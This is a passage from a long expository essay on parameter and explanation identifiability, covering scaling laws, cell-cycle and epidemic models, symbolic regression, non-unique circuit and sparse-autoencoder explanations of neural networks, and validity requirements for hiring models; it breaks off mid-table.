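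A different readable formula can also lead to a different interpretation. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object that in Chinchilla's formula a larger model is always better, however little data there is. Their version adds a term for overfitting, c·N^γ/D^δ, which makes the loss rise when a model is too large for its data. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, including those on Chinchilla's own runs. But it has eight coefficients to fit, and at a fixed ratio the overfitting term becomes another power of N. A lab with runs at a single ratio would have even less chance of separating the effects of limited model size, limited data and overfitting.

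A lab with runs at only one ratio can still fit L = ψ·N^−α + E, which mathematically requires at least three model sizes, and forecast somewhat larger models at the same ratio. If it wants to know whether to spend its next budget on parameters or on text, Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing the runs evenly between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400, with the same broad range of model sizes at both. A third ratio between them adds little information about A and B, but it lets the lab notice if the formula itself is wrong.

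## Equations in biology and equations found by computer search

Cell biologists were arguing about loosely determined parameters long before anyone fitted a scaling law. A typical model of a cell has a differential equation for each type of molecule and a named rate for each reaction. Even a long model is readable, because a biologist can name the reaction each term represents. But researchers can measure few of these rates inside a living cell, so they usually estimate the rates by fitting the model to recordings of how the whole system behaves.

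### Two models of a dividing frog egg

The cells of an early frog embryo divide together in a regular rhythm. A protein called cyclin B builds up and activates an enzyme, Cdk1. Once Cdk1 activity passes a threshold, the cell starts to divide and to destroy its cyclin B, so the activity falls and the cycle starts again. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of this cycle.

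The detailed model includes the proteins that make the switch abrupt and has 5 variables and 13 free parameters. The minimal model replaces those proteins with one S-shaped curve, taken from earlier experiments, relating Cdk1 activity to the activity of the machinery that destroys cyclin. This leaves 2 variables and 3 free parameters. Both models produce similar cycles of about 40 minutes.

Gelens and colleagues then tested how tightly the 40-minute period constrains the rates at which the cell makes and destroys cyclin. They scanned pairs of these rates for those that could give a period within a minute of 40. About 85% of the pairs could do so in the detailed model, given suitable values for its other 11 parameters, compared with only about 2% in the minimal model.

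Some of the gap between 85% and 2% is probably due to extra data, because the minimal model was given an additional measurement, the curve. Gelens and colleagues reply that the curve would be of little use in the detailed model, since many settings of its 11 internal parameters produce the same curve. That is a fair point about the 11 parameters, but it is less convincing about the two rates in the scan. A detailed model restricted to settings that reproduce the curve should behave much like the minimal one, and they did not run the scan with that restriction.

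The minimal model does give some insight into the mechanism. It shows that a switch with the measured curve, plus steady production and destruction of cyclin, is enough to keep the clock running, and that the proteins behind the curve affect the rhythm only through the curve's shape. The detailed model has separate terms for those proteins, so researchers could use it to simulate a drug that blocks one of them. But the predicted effect could depend heavily on the 11 parameters that the period only weakly constrains.

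### Stiff and sloppy directions

The formula y = a·b·x shows how biologists measure this looseness. Suppose a changes by a small proportion u and b by a small proportion w. The prediction then changes by a proportion u + w, and the misfit grows as (u + w)². As a matrix, this is

H = [1 1; 1 1]

with eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 2 belongs to the direction in which a and b rise together, which quickly spoils the fit. The 0 belongs to the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the fit at all. Biologists call directions with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. The distance a setting can move before the misfit reaches a given level is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue.

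An eigenvalue of exactly zero means the parameters are structurally non-identifiable, but in most biological models the smallest eigenvalues are tiny, not zero. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, calculated the eigenvalues for 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms, with about ten to more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. In those models, the parameters could move over a thousand times further in the loosest direction than in the tightest for the same change in the model's behavior.

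The eigenvalues were also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating the important parameter combinations from the unimportant ones. Most combinations involved many parameters, so a biologist couldn't fix a model by deleting a few unimportant parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting better data of the same kind. With 100 measurements per parameter, covering every molecule and each with an error of 10%, many parameters in most of the models would still have a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

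White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that sloppiness is not the same as non-identifiability. The eigenvalues can differ enormously and still all be large enough for the data to determine every parameter.

### Firm predictions from loose parameters

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded from their survey that modellers should worry about the quality of their predictions and much less about their parameter values. Their main example was a model by Brown and colleagues of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its 48 parameters were fitted to only 68 data points, and the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still gave a tight prediction of how one signalling protein would respond after a drug blocked part of the pathway. Experiments confirmed some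 of its predictions of this kind.

Measuring the parameters one by one would have been a worse way to make the same prediction, which involves 24 of the 48. Researchers would have had to measure all 24 to within about 25%. If they measured 23 but knew the last only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction would usually be useless. Fitting the model to the behaviour of the whole system avoids this problem because it determines the stiff combinations of parameters directly. Modellers still rely on this argument, and *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, a 2025 study of yeast, cites it as a reason to build a large model despite uncertain rates.

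The argument works when a prediction depends only on parameter combinations that the data determine, but the effect of an intervention can easily depend on others. Kao and Eisenberg (2018), in *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model*, fitted a standard dengue model to weekly case counts from Kaohsiung, Taiwan, in 2010. None of the six fitted parameters was practically identifiable. The basic reproduction number R₀, which has to exceed 1 for an outbreak to grow, hardly changed across parameter settings that fitted about equally well. They then used two of these settings to simulate a control programme that removed 10% of mosquito larvae each day. The epidemic barely shrank with one setting but died out early with the other.

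The fitted values explain the difference. Removing 10% a day adds about 0.1 to the rate at which the model loses larvae:

| | Original fit | Alternative fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito-to-human transmission | 14.15 | 38.10 |
| Daily loss rate of larvae | 4.18 | 0.15 |
| R₀ before the programme | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Long-run fall in larvae | about 5% | about 60% |
| R₀ during the programme | about 1.27 | about 0.8 |

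The last two rows follow from the model's steady-state formula and the fitted values. Adding 0.1 to the larval loss rate has little effect if the rate is already 4.18, but a large effect if it is 0.15. The case counts had determined R₀ but not the loss rate, which is what the programme changes. A health department that trusted the model because its R₀ was stable could have paid for a programme that had almost no effect.

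Brown's model may have done better partly because its training data included a few experiments that disabled parts of the pathway. A modeller can check whether the data support a prediction by making it with many parameter settings that fit about equally well. If the results differ as much as they do for dengue, the data don't support the prediction.

Better experiments can make parameter estimates more precise, but they can also reveal that the model is wrong. Apgar and colleagues searched more than 160,000 possible experiments for Brown's model and found five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. White and colleagues tested this plan by simulating the five experiments with a more realistic 70-parameter model, which stood in for the cell, and fitting Brown's simpler model to the results. If the simpler model had been adequate, the total misfit would have been about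 7,000, but it was never below 96,000.

The simpler model left out intermediate reaction steps that had made no visible difference in the original experiments but did in the new ones. Even after allowing for the poor fit, the nominal uncertainty in the parameters was only about 40%, far better than before, yet the model could no longer predict. White and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with real data on how intestinal cells survive radiation. With 19 experiments, the estimated error from the model's simplifications was 0.76 times the measurement noise. With 35 experiments, 9 of them under new conditions chosen to determine the parameters, it was twice the noise. A parameter can have a narrow interval in a wrong model, as with the slip rate for pupils who never slip.

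### Checking a model step by step

Biologists have a standard procedure for these problems, and Kostanian and Beklaryan borrowed its theory for their forgetting rates. It starts with a symbolic test for structural identifiability, which needs the equations and a list of what researchers will measure, but no data. Alsammani works through a model of a virus inside a patient:

dT/dt = s − d·T − β·T·V

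dI/dt = β·T·V − δ·I

dV/dt = p·I − c·V

T is the number of healthy cells that the virus can infect, I is the number of infected cells, and V is the amount of free virus. The body makes healthy cells at rate s, and they die at rate d. The virus infects healthy cells at rate β. Infected cells die at rate δ and release virus at rate p, and the body clears the virus at rate c. Suppose doctors measure only V.

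The software eliminates T and I by differentiating and substituting, until it has an equation that contains only V and its derivatives. The coefficients of that equation show what the measurements can determine. Eliminating I, for example, gives

V″ + (c + δ)V′ + c·δ·V = p·β·T·V

where c and δ appear only as a sum and a product, so swapping them makes no difference. After eliminating T as well, the identifiable combinations are d, β, c + δ, c·δ and p·s. It's easy to confirm by hand that p and s are tied: doubling s, T and I while halving p leaves V unchanged.

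The modeller can now rewrite the equations in terms of what the data determine. Let X = p·T, Y = p·I and σ = p·s. Then

dX/dt = σ − d·X − β·X·V

dY/dt = β·X·V − δ·Y

dV/dt = Y − c·V

This model makes the same predictions for V with one fewer parameter. X is the rate at which the healthy cells would release virus if all of them became infected, so the model no longer gives the number of cells. Doctors need outside knowledge to tell c from δ. Alsammani cites HIV research that found an average lifetime of 0.3 days for a virus particle and 2.2 days for an infected cell, so c should be the larger rate.

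The next step is to check whether the real, noisy data are good enough, usually with a profile likelihood. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records how much worse the best fit becomes. As an example, take the standard formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction,

speed = V·x / (K + x)

where x is the concentration of the raw material, V is now the maximum speed, and K is the concentration that gives half of it. Suppose the truth is V = 20 and K = 10, and a chemist measures the speed at concentrations of 1, 2 and 3, with a standard error of 0.2. To keep the example simple, let the three measurements happen to be exactly right. The misfit below is the sum of squared errors divided by 0.2².

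| K (fixed) | Best V | V/K | Misfit | Predicted speed at x = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 17 |
| 20 | 36 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 100 | 164 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 55 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 | 2.5 | 80 |

The usual 95% interval for K contains every value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest, a threshold that comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here the interval starts at about 3.5 and has no upper end, because even a straight line fits well enough. A profile that stays flat on one side like this is the usual sign of practical non-identifiability, according to *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning* (2025). K is still structurally identifiable, since perfect data would give exactly 10. The ratio V/K, which is the slope at low concentrations,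 varies by less than a factor of two across the table.

The last step is to measure something new or accept a simpler model. One measurement at x = 50 would remove most of the uncertainty about K, because the predictions there range from 8 to 80. More measurements between 1 and 3 would also reduce it, but slowly. A chemist who only needs speeds at low concentrations can use the slope instead.

### When the combination means nothing

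Rewriting a model works well when the identifiable combination is something a scientist would want to know, such as a slope. The combinations in Alsammani's cholera model are harder to interpret. In the model, people catch the disease from each other at rate β₁ or from contaminated water at rate β₂. Infected people shed bacteria into the water at rate ξ and recover at rate γ, and the bacteria die off at rate μ. If health officials count only new cases, the identifiable combinations are β₁, γ + μ, γ·μ and β₁·μ + β₂·ξ. No process happens at rate γ + μ, and the last combination mixes infection from people with the death of bacteria.

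Alsammani gives two settings that produce the same case counts from suitable starting points. Both have β₁ = 0.3:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, γ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bacterial death rate, μ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Infection through water, β₂·ξ | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| R₀ from personal contact, β₁/γ | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| R₀ from water, β₂·ξ/(γ·μ) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Total R₀ | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The odd combination is useful because dividing it by γ·μ gives the total R₀, but the total isn't enough for an official to decide whether to clean the water. If cleaning stopped all infection through water, R₀ would fall to 0.6 in setting A, which would end the outbreak, but only to 1.2 in setting B, which wouldn't. Rewriting the model in identifiable combinations would remove the quantities the official needs. Counting how many people are ill at a given time, as well as how many fall ill, would solve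 the problem because it separates the recovery rate from the bacterial death rate.

### Equations with a learned term

Some modellers now write down the reactions they understand and let a neural network learn the rest. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) argues that this makes a good fit easier to get but harder to interpret. The learned term can compensate for mistakes in the written equations. Suppose a substance disappears at a total rate of 0.5x, and the model is dx/dt = −k·x + g(x), where g is a neural network. With k = 0.2, the network can learn −0.3x, and with k = 0.9 it can learn +0.4x. Both versions fit perfectly. If a drug doubles k, the total rate rises to 0.7x in the first version and 1.4x in the second.

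The network's inputs also matter. Van Aalst and colleagues simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure and compared learned terms with different inputs. The best-fitting set of inputs included a variable influenced by hidden causes of both the dose and the blood pressure. Including it created a false association between dose and pressure, and the resulting model predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure. A model with different inputs fit worse but correctly predicted a decrease.

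They recommend reporting the range of predictions from many models that fit equally well. They warn that wide disagreement is strong evidence that the data don't determine the answer, while agreement is only weak evidence that they do, because every model might use the same wrong inputs.

### Searching for the equation itself

In symbolic regression, the form of the equation is also uncertain. A program tries combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sines, fits the parameters of each, and returns a formula. It must weigh accuracy against length, because a long enough formula can fit any dataset.

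Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, argue for using description length. Imagine sending someone the data in as short a message as possible, by stating a formula and then listing the errors it leaves. A complicated formula takes longer to state but leaves smaller errors to list. The total length is approximately

−ln p(m) + ½(k + 1)·ln N − ln L

where p(m) is the probability given to the formula before seeing the data, k is its number of parameters, N is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data at the best fit. With 100 data points, each parameter adds ½ ln 100, or 2.3 units. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo set p(m) according to how often each operation appears in a collection of existing formulas.

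The rule a program uses to choose among formulas can determine whether it finds the right one. In one test, PySR, a popular symbolic regression program, ran with its default settings on data that consisted of the number 31 plus random noise. It returned a complicated formula every time, even with 1,000 data points. Someone who saw only this output would have had a readable equation for a relationship that didn't exist. PySR chose the formula at which extra complexity brought the biggest improvement, so it could not choose a constant, which has no simpler formula to be compared with. A program that minimised description length found the constant every time.

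Even the best rule fails when the data are too noisy. Suppose the true formula's output has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of s², and stating the true formula costs 20 units more than stating a constant. Using the true formula shortens the list of errors by

(N/2)·ln(1 + 1/s²)

With 100 data points and s = 1, this saves 35 units, so the true formula gives a shorter message than the constant. With s = 2 it saves only 11 units, and the constant's message is shorter. The two messages are equally long at about s = 1.4, but with 400 data points this would happen at about s = 3.

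Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, use this comparison to find a noise level above which no method can recover the true formula from the data alone. The actual limit can be lower, because another wrong formula may score better than the true one at a noise level where the constant does not. In their simulations of one formula with 100 data points, a wrong formula sometimes scored better once the noise reached about 0.6, and nearly always did above 2. The limit applies only when there is no other information about the formula. For example, a physicist who knows that energy must be conserved can rule out formulas that the data alone can't.

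Noise affected the predictions much less than the choice of formula. When the noise was very high, the selected formula was wrong but predicted new data about as well as the true one, because noise caused nearly all of the error. Predictions were worst near the limit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that near this limit, many different formulas (a Rashomon set) describe the data about equally well, and that this seems to be normal with real data.

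### Short formulas and mechanisms

Formulas from a search often contain parts that do nothing. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, remove them after fitting. Their program looks for parameters that could be set to zero, merged or taken to an extreme, refits the shorter formula, and keeps it if it still predicts held-out data well. They found that sensitivity alone is a poor guide to which parameters can be removed, since a sloppy direction can make a real contribution and a stiff one can be close to a simpler formula. The pruned formulas were much shorter, which makes them easier to read, and often more accurate. But a test on held-out data can't show that the remaining terms match the mechanism.

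Checking formulas against background theory is a stronger test. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (2023) presents a system that searches for formulas that fit the data and follow logically from known principles. The system assumes that these principles are consistent and complete enough to explain the phenomenon, which is a demanding assumption in cell biology.

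The enzyme formula V·x/(K + x) shows why finding the right equation may not reveal the mechanism. In the textbook account, the enzyme binds the raw material and then releases the product, and K equals the rate of unbinding plus the rate of product release, divided by the rate of binding. White and colleagues note that many other mechanisms lead to the same approximate formula, including one in which the bound material changes shape before release and K depends on more rates. A search program could recover the formula exactly, and a chemist could measure K precisely, without learning which of these reactions takes place. To find out, the chemist would have to observe the short-lived intermediate compounds.

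## Several explanations of the same neural network

Chemists can't easily watch an enzyme's intermediate steps, but researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record every internal value and change any of them during a run. Explaining a black box after training still raises the identifiability problem. Nobody can use a list of a billion weights as an explanation, so researchers look for a short algorithm that summarises what the weights do, and several algorithms can fit the same weights.

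### Circuits and swaps

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these algorithms. An explanation consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step happens. Researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task when everything else is switched off.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal neurons, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals X. If you switch off either neuron, the network still gives the right output through the other. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore three circuits that make no errors.

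A stricter test is to run the network on one input, replace a neuron's value with the one it had on another input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In the example, if X is 0 but A is given the value it had when X was 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that includes only B wrongly predicts 0, because A has no role in it. The same swap on B rules out the explanation that includes only A, which leaves the circuit with both neurons.

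### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation is a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, with each gate assigned to part of the network.

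They tried both of the field's usual strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out which gates its neurons compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and use swaps to look for neurons that behave like its steps. Each strategy raises two questions about uniqueness:

| Strategy | Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Does only one circuit work? | 85 circuits made no errors |
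| Circuit first | Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | 536 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Algorithm first | Does only one algorithm fit? | Both of the algorithms they tried fitted perfectly |
| Algorithm first | Does an algorithm fit in only one place? | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms |

A circuit with a handful of neurons can have hundreds of interpretations because researchers can choose different cutoffs for converting a neuron's continuous value into a gate's output of 0 or 1. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron has its highest value when both inputs are 0, a middle value when one input is 1, and its lowest value when both are 1. If a researcher counts values above 0.321 as 1, the neuron is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. With a cutoff of −0.003, it is a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. There are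 similar choices for later neurons, and one circuit in this network has 24 valid interpretations.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, so a working circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. In the network with the NOR-or-NAND neuron, 4 of the 56 possible formulas for XOR passed the swap test, in a total of 12 placements. Those four formulas are logically two calculations, each written in two ways with some of the 0s and 1s exchanged, which is the same harmless renaming that occurs in mixture models. The two calculations still differ, because one combines "at least one input is 1" with "not both", while the other does the same and then checks again that at least one input is 1.

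Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training changed the number of explanations but didn't produce a unique one. The number fell as networks had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

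These counts can't be extrapolated to large language models, which are too big to search this way. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its final layers, but they searched only those layers, which had at most three neurons each. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

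### Different circuits in language models

Researchers have since looked for competing circuits in real language models. A common test is to have the model complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that do this in GPT-2, a 2019 model, and penalised each new search for reusing connections already found. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each was 100% accurate by itself, yet they shared only 96 connections. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about half as many.

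The two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

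A small set of shared connections also seems to account for much of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits found in 20 searches had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no connection is indispensable. They identified three especially important connections and found good circuits without them for each of the task's two sentence patterns. When a single circuit had to handle both patterns, they couldn't get above 80% accuracy without those three.

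Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a sequence-copying task, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits differed, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also ran their tests on small networks known to use different components for two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

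Their result is a good reason not to treat Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits as 85 rival mechanisms, but it is less reassuring about the reports that analysts write. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for GPT-2's circuit on the name-completion task using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two statements picked at random had a 73% chance of disagreeing. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a widespread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a small circuit in the late layers.

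Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method had found something real. Mahale also reports that the circuits agreed in function barely more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared computation. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the study covers one model and one task.

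### Explanations as statistical estimates

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysts had run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. *Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability researchers risk similar mistakes. It recommends treating every explanation as an estimate from a limited number of runs, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against a network known not to contain the supposed mechanism.

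A simple test of this kind compares the trained network with copies that have random weights. If the researcher analyses B random copies in the same way, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to "probes", simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, because a random network still passes along information from the words. In Pythia-160M, however, probes that predicted the location of a named place did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than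 on randomised ones.

When researchers test neurons by replacing their activations, the choice of replacement values affects what the test can detect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the answers barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of information about any particular city. From the zeroing test alone, a researcher could easily have mistaken them for a "capital cities" group.

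We can't use random networks to choose between two explanations that both describe the trained network well. In that case, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits and trying more kinds of intervention. If at least one explanation is exactly right, each additional intervention either shrinks the set of explanations that fit perfectly or leaves it unchanged. The swap on neuron A shrank the set in the two-neuron example, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which swaps will help.

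Yavuz also examined a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen3 model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three smaller models similar two-step questions and set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce this change alone. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so the groups may be parts of one mechanism in which any sufficiently strong part can change the answer. But calling either group "the" neurons responsible would still be misleading.

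### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some philosophers doubt that a network has one correct explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. They would judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a good answer when two explanations differ only in their level of detail. It doesn't fully cover the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the level of detail fixed. The neuron that can be read as NOR or NAND carries enough information for both gates, but the two readings disagree about the network itself, because they differ on which distinction the later neurons use.

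A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network. How far this helps depends on their goal. In the two-neuron network, an explanation that mentions only A predicts every ordinary output correctly. But an engineer who relied on it and switched off A to stop the network from ever outputting 1 would fail, because B would still work. Explanations that agree on every tested input can also disagree on new ones.

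Stricter criteria could narrow the choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, each apparently valid. To choose between such explanations, they recommend the virtues that philosophers look for in scientific theories, such as simplicity and the ability to explain many observations together. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that any small change would make them worse. Formally, the explanation is at a local maximum of

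log(accuracy) − complexity

These criteria would count against the XOR formula with the redundant check. But a function can have many local maxima, and different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Simplicity can also favour a wrong answer. In the two-neuron network, the simplest error-free circuits are A alone and B alone, which are equally simple and both fail the swap test. It is safer to compare explanations by simplicity after interventions have ruled out those that leave out working parts.

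### Features that change between runs

Researchers often describe circuits in terms of learned features instead of neurons. They can learn these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then name each feature after the texts that activate it. Because the features are latent factors, they can be indeterminate in the same way as the factors behind test scores or images.

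In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, where a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs on average. However, they used a fairly loose standard for a match, allowing the two features' directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees.

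Most features in the study reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The stable ones carried most of the information the model needed to predict text. The unstable ones mostly responded to details such as word fragments and punctuation, but together they covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run. That region is comparable to an identifiable combination of parameters. The individual features that divide it up differ between runs, like the rotated axes for coding and vision ability.

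Under strong enough assumptions, the features are unique. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds each internal representation from a few sufficiently distinct features, and that the data include a rich enough range of their combinations. They prove that only one efficient dictionary of features exists in that case, apart from the order of its entries. Any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe a text. Because the theorem doesn't show that real models work this way, Peng and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in 4,000-feature dictionaries also appeared in all five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,000 features.

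Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the model's values equally well, and still explain the same input with different features. They also give conditions that nearly rule this out, including accurate reconstruction and sufficiently distinct features. On artificial data that suited their theory, two runs of their most elaborate design agreed almost perfectly about which features were active, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the overlap was only 0.375, slightly below the 0.398 of a standard autoencoder. A simpler change to the standard design increased the overlap to 0.631. Nelson and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement arises because training often fails to find the best solution.

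### Compared with a readable formula

Explaining a black box afterwards leaves the original non-identifiability in place and adds a new kind. People using y = a·b·x are unsure only about the student, while people using a black box may also be unsure which short explanation of the model's calculation is right. Rudin objected that such explanations must sometimes disagree with the model. Méloux and colleagues found that different explanations can all agree with the model on every test.

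An additive score can also be written in several ways, but they all compute the same function. Two circuits proposed to explain a neural network, however, can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs but predict different results when someone changes a neuron.

Researchers can choose between circuits by experimenting on the network. An engineer with access to it can change any neuron and rerun the network thousands of times, whereas a psychologist can't set a pupil's forgetting rate to a chosen value and see what happens. Some explanations of a network may seem equally good only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them.

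Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income or a recent missed payment, and one applicant has both. An analyst who changes only one of these will see no effect and may conclude that it is irrelevant. To discover that both matter, the analyst has to think of changing them together. If the bank used the written rule "refuse if income is low or a payment was missed", the applicant could see both reasons by reading it.

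## What regulators and overseers can require of a readable model

An applicant who reads the bank's rule learns why the bank refused the loan, but not whether a missed payment is good evidence of what the bank infers from it, such as carelessness with money. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose requiring institutions to justify such inferences before acting on them. For each important claim about people, the institution would write a "Validity Case", a documented argument that links the claim to evidence, states the assumptions behind it and specifies which uses the evidence supports. An assessor would then check whether the argument holds.

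They derive this duty from a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They think existing rights to correct personal data don't go far enough. For example, a job applicant may agree that a firm recorded her work history accurately but dispute that it shows poor integrity.

### Three claims behind one hiring score

In one worked example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model has predicted well for past hires, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is claiming that this applicant will probably leave, that she isn't diligent, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment.

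Each claim needs its own evidence. For the forecast, the firm has to define retention so that it separates resignations from dismissals, and show that a model tested on past hires also works for applicants the firm used to reject. Good forecasts don't show that the model measures diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. They don't show that the policy helps either, since that depends on whom the firm hires instead.

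Publishing the formula would not close any of these gaps. Mukundan and colleagues point out that source code, parameters and lists of important inputs can explain how a model produced a score without showing what the score means.

### Why a good forecast leaves the explanation open

Their argument about identifiability takes one line of algebra. Let o be everything the employer records about a person and z something it never observes, such as diligence. The records have a distribution p(o). A theory of how diligence relates to the records is a conditional distribution q(z | o), which gives the chance that someone with a particular record is diligent. Together they give

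p_q(o, z) = p(o)·q(z | o)

For each record, the chances of being diligent and not being diligent add up to 1, so summing over z gives back p(o) whatever q is. Suppose 70% of the people the firm hires stay for a year:

| Theory | Diligent, among those who stayed | Diligent, among those who left | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is a sign of poor diligence | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Leaving has nothing to do with diligence | 50% | 50% | 70% |
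| Diligent people get better offers and leave | 40% | 80% | 70% |

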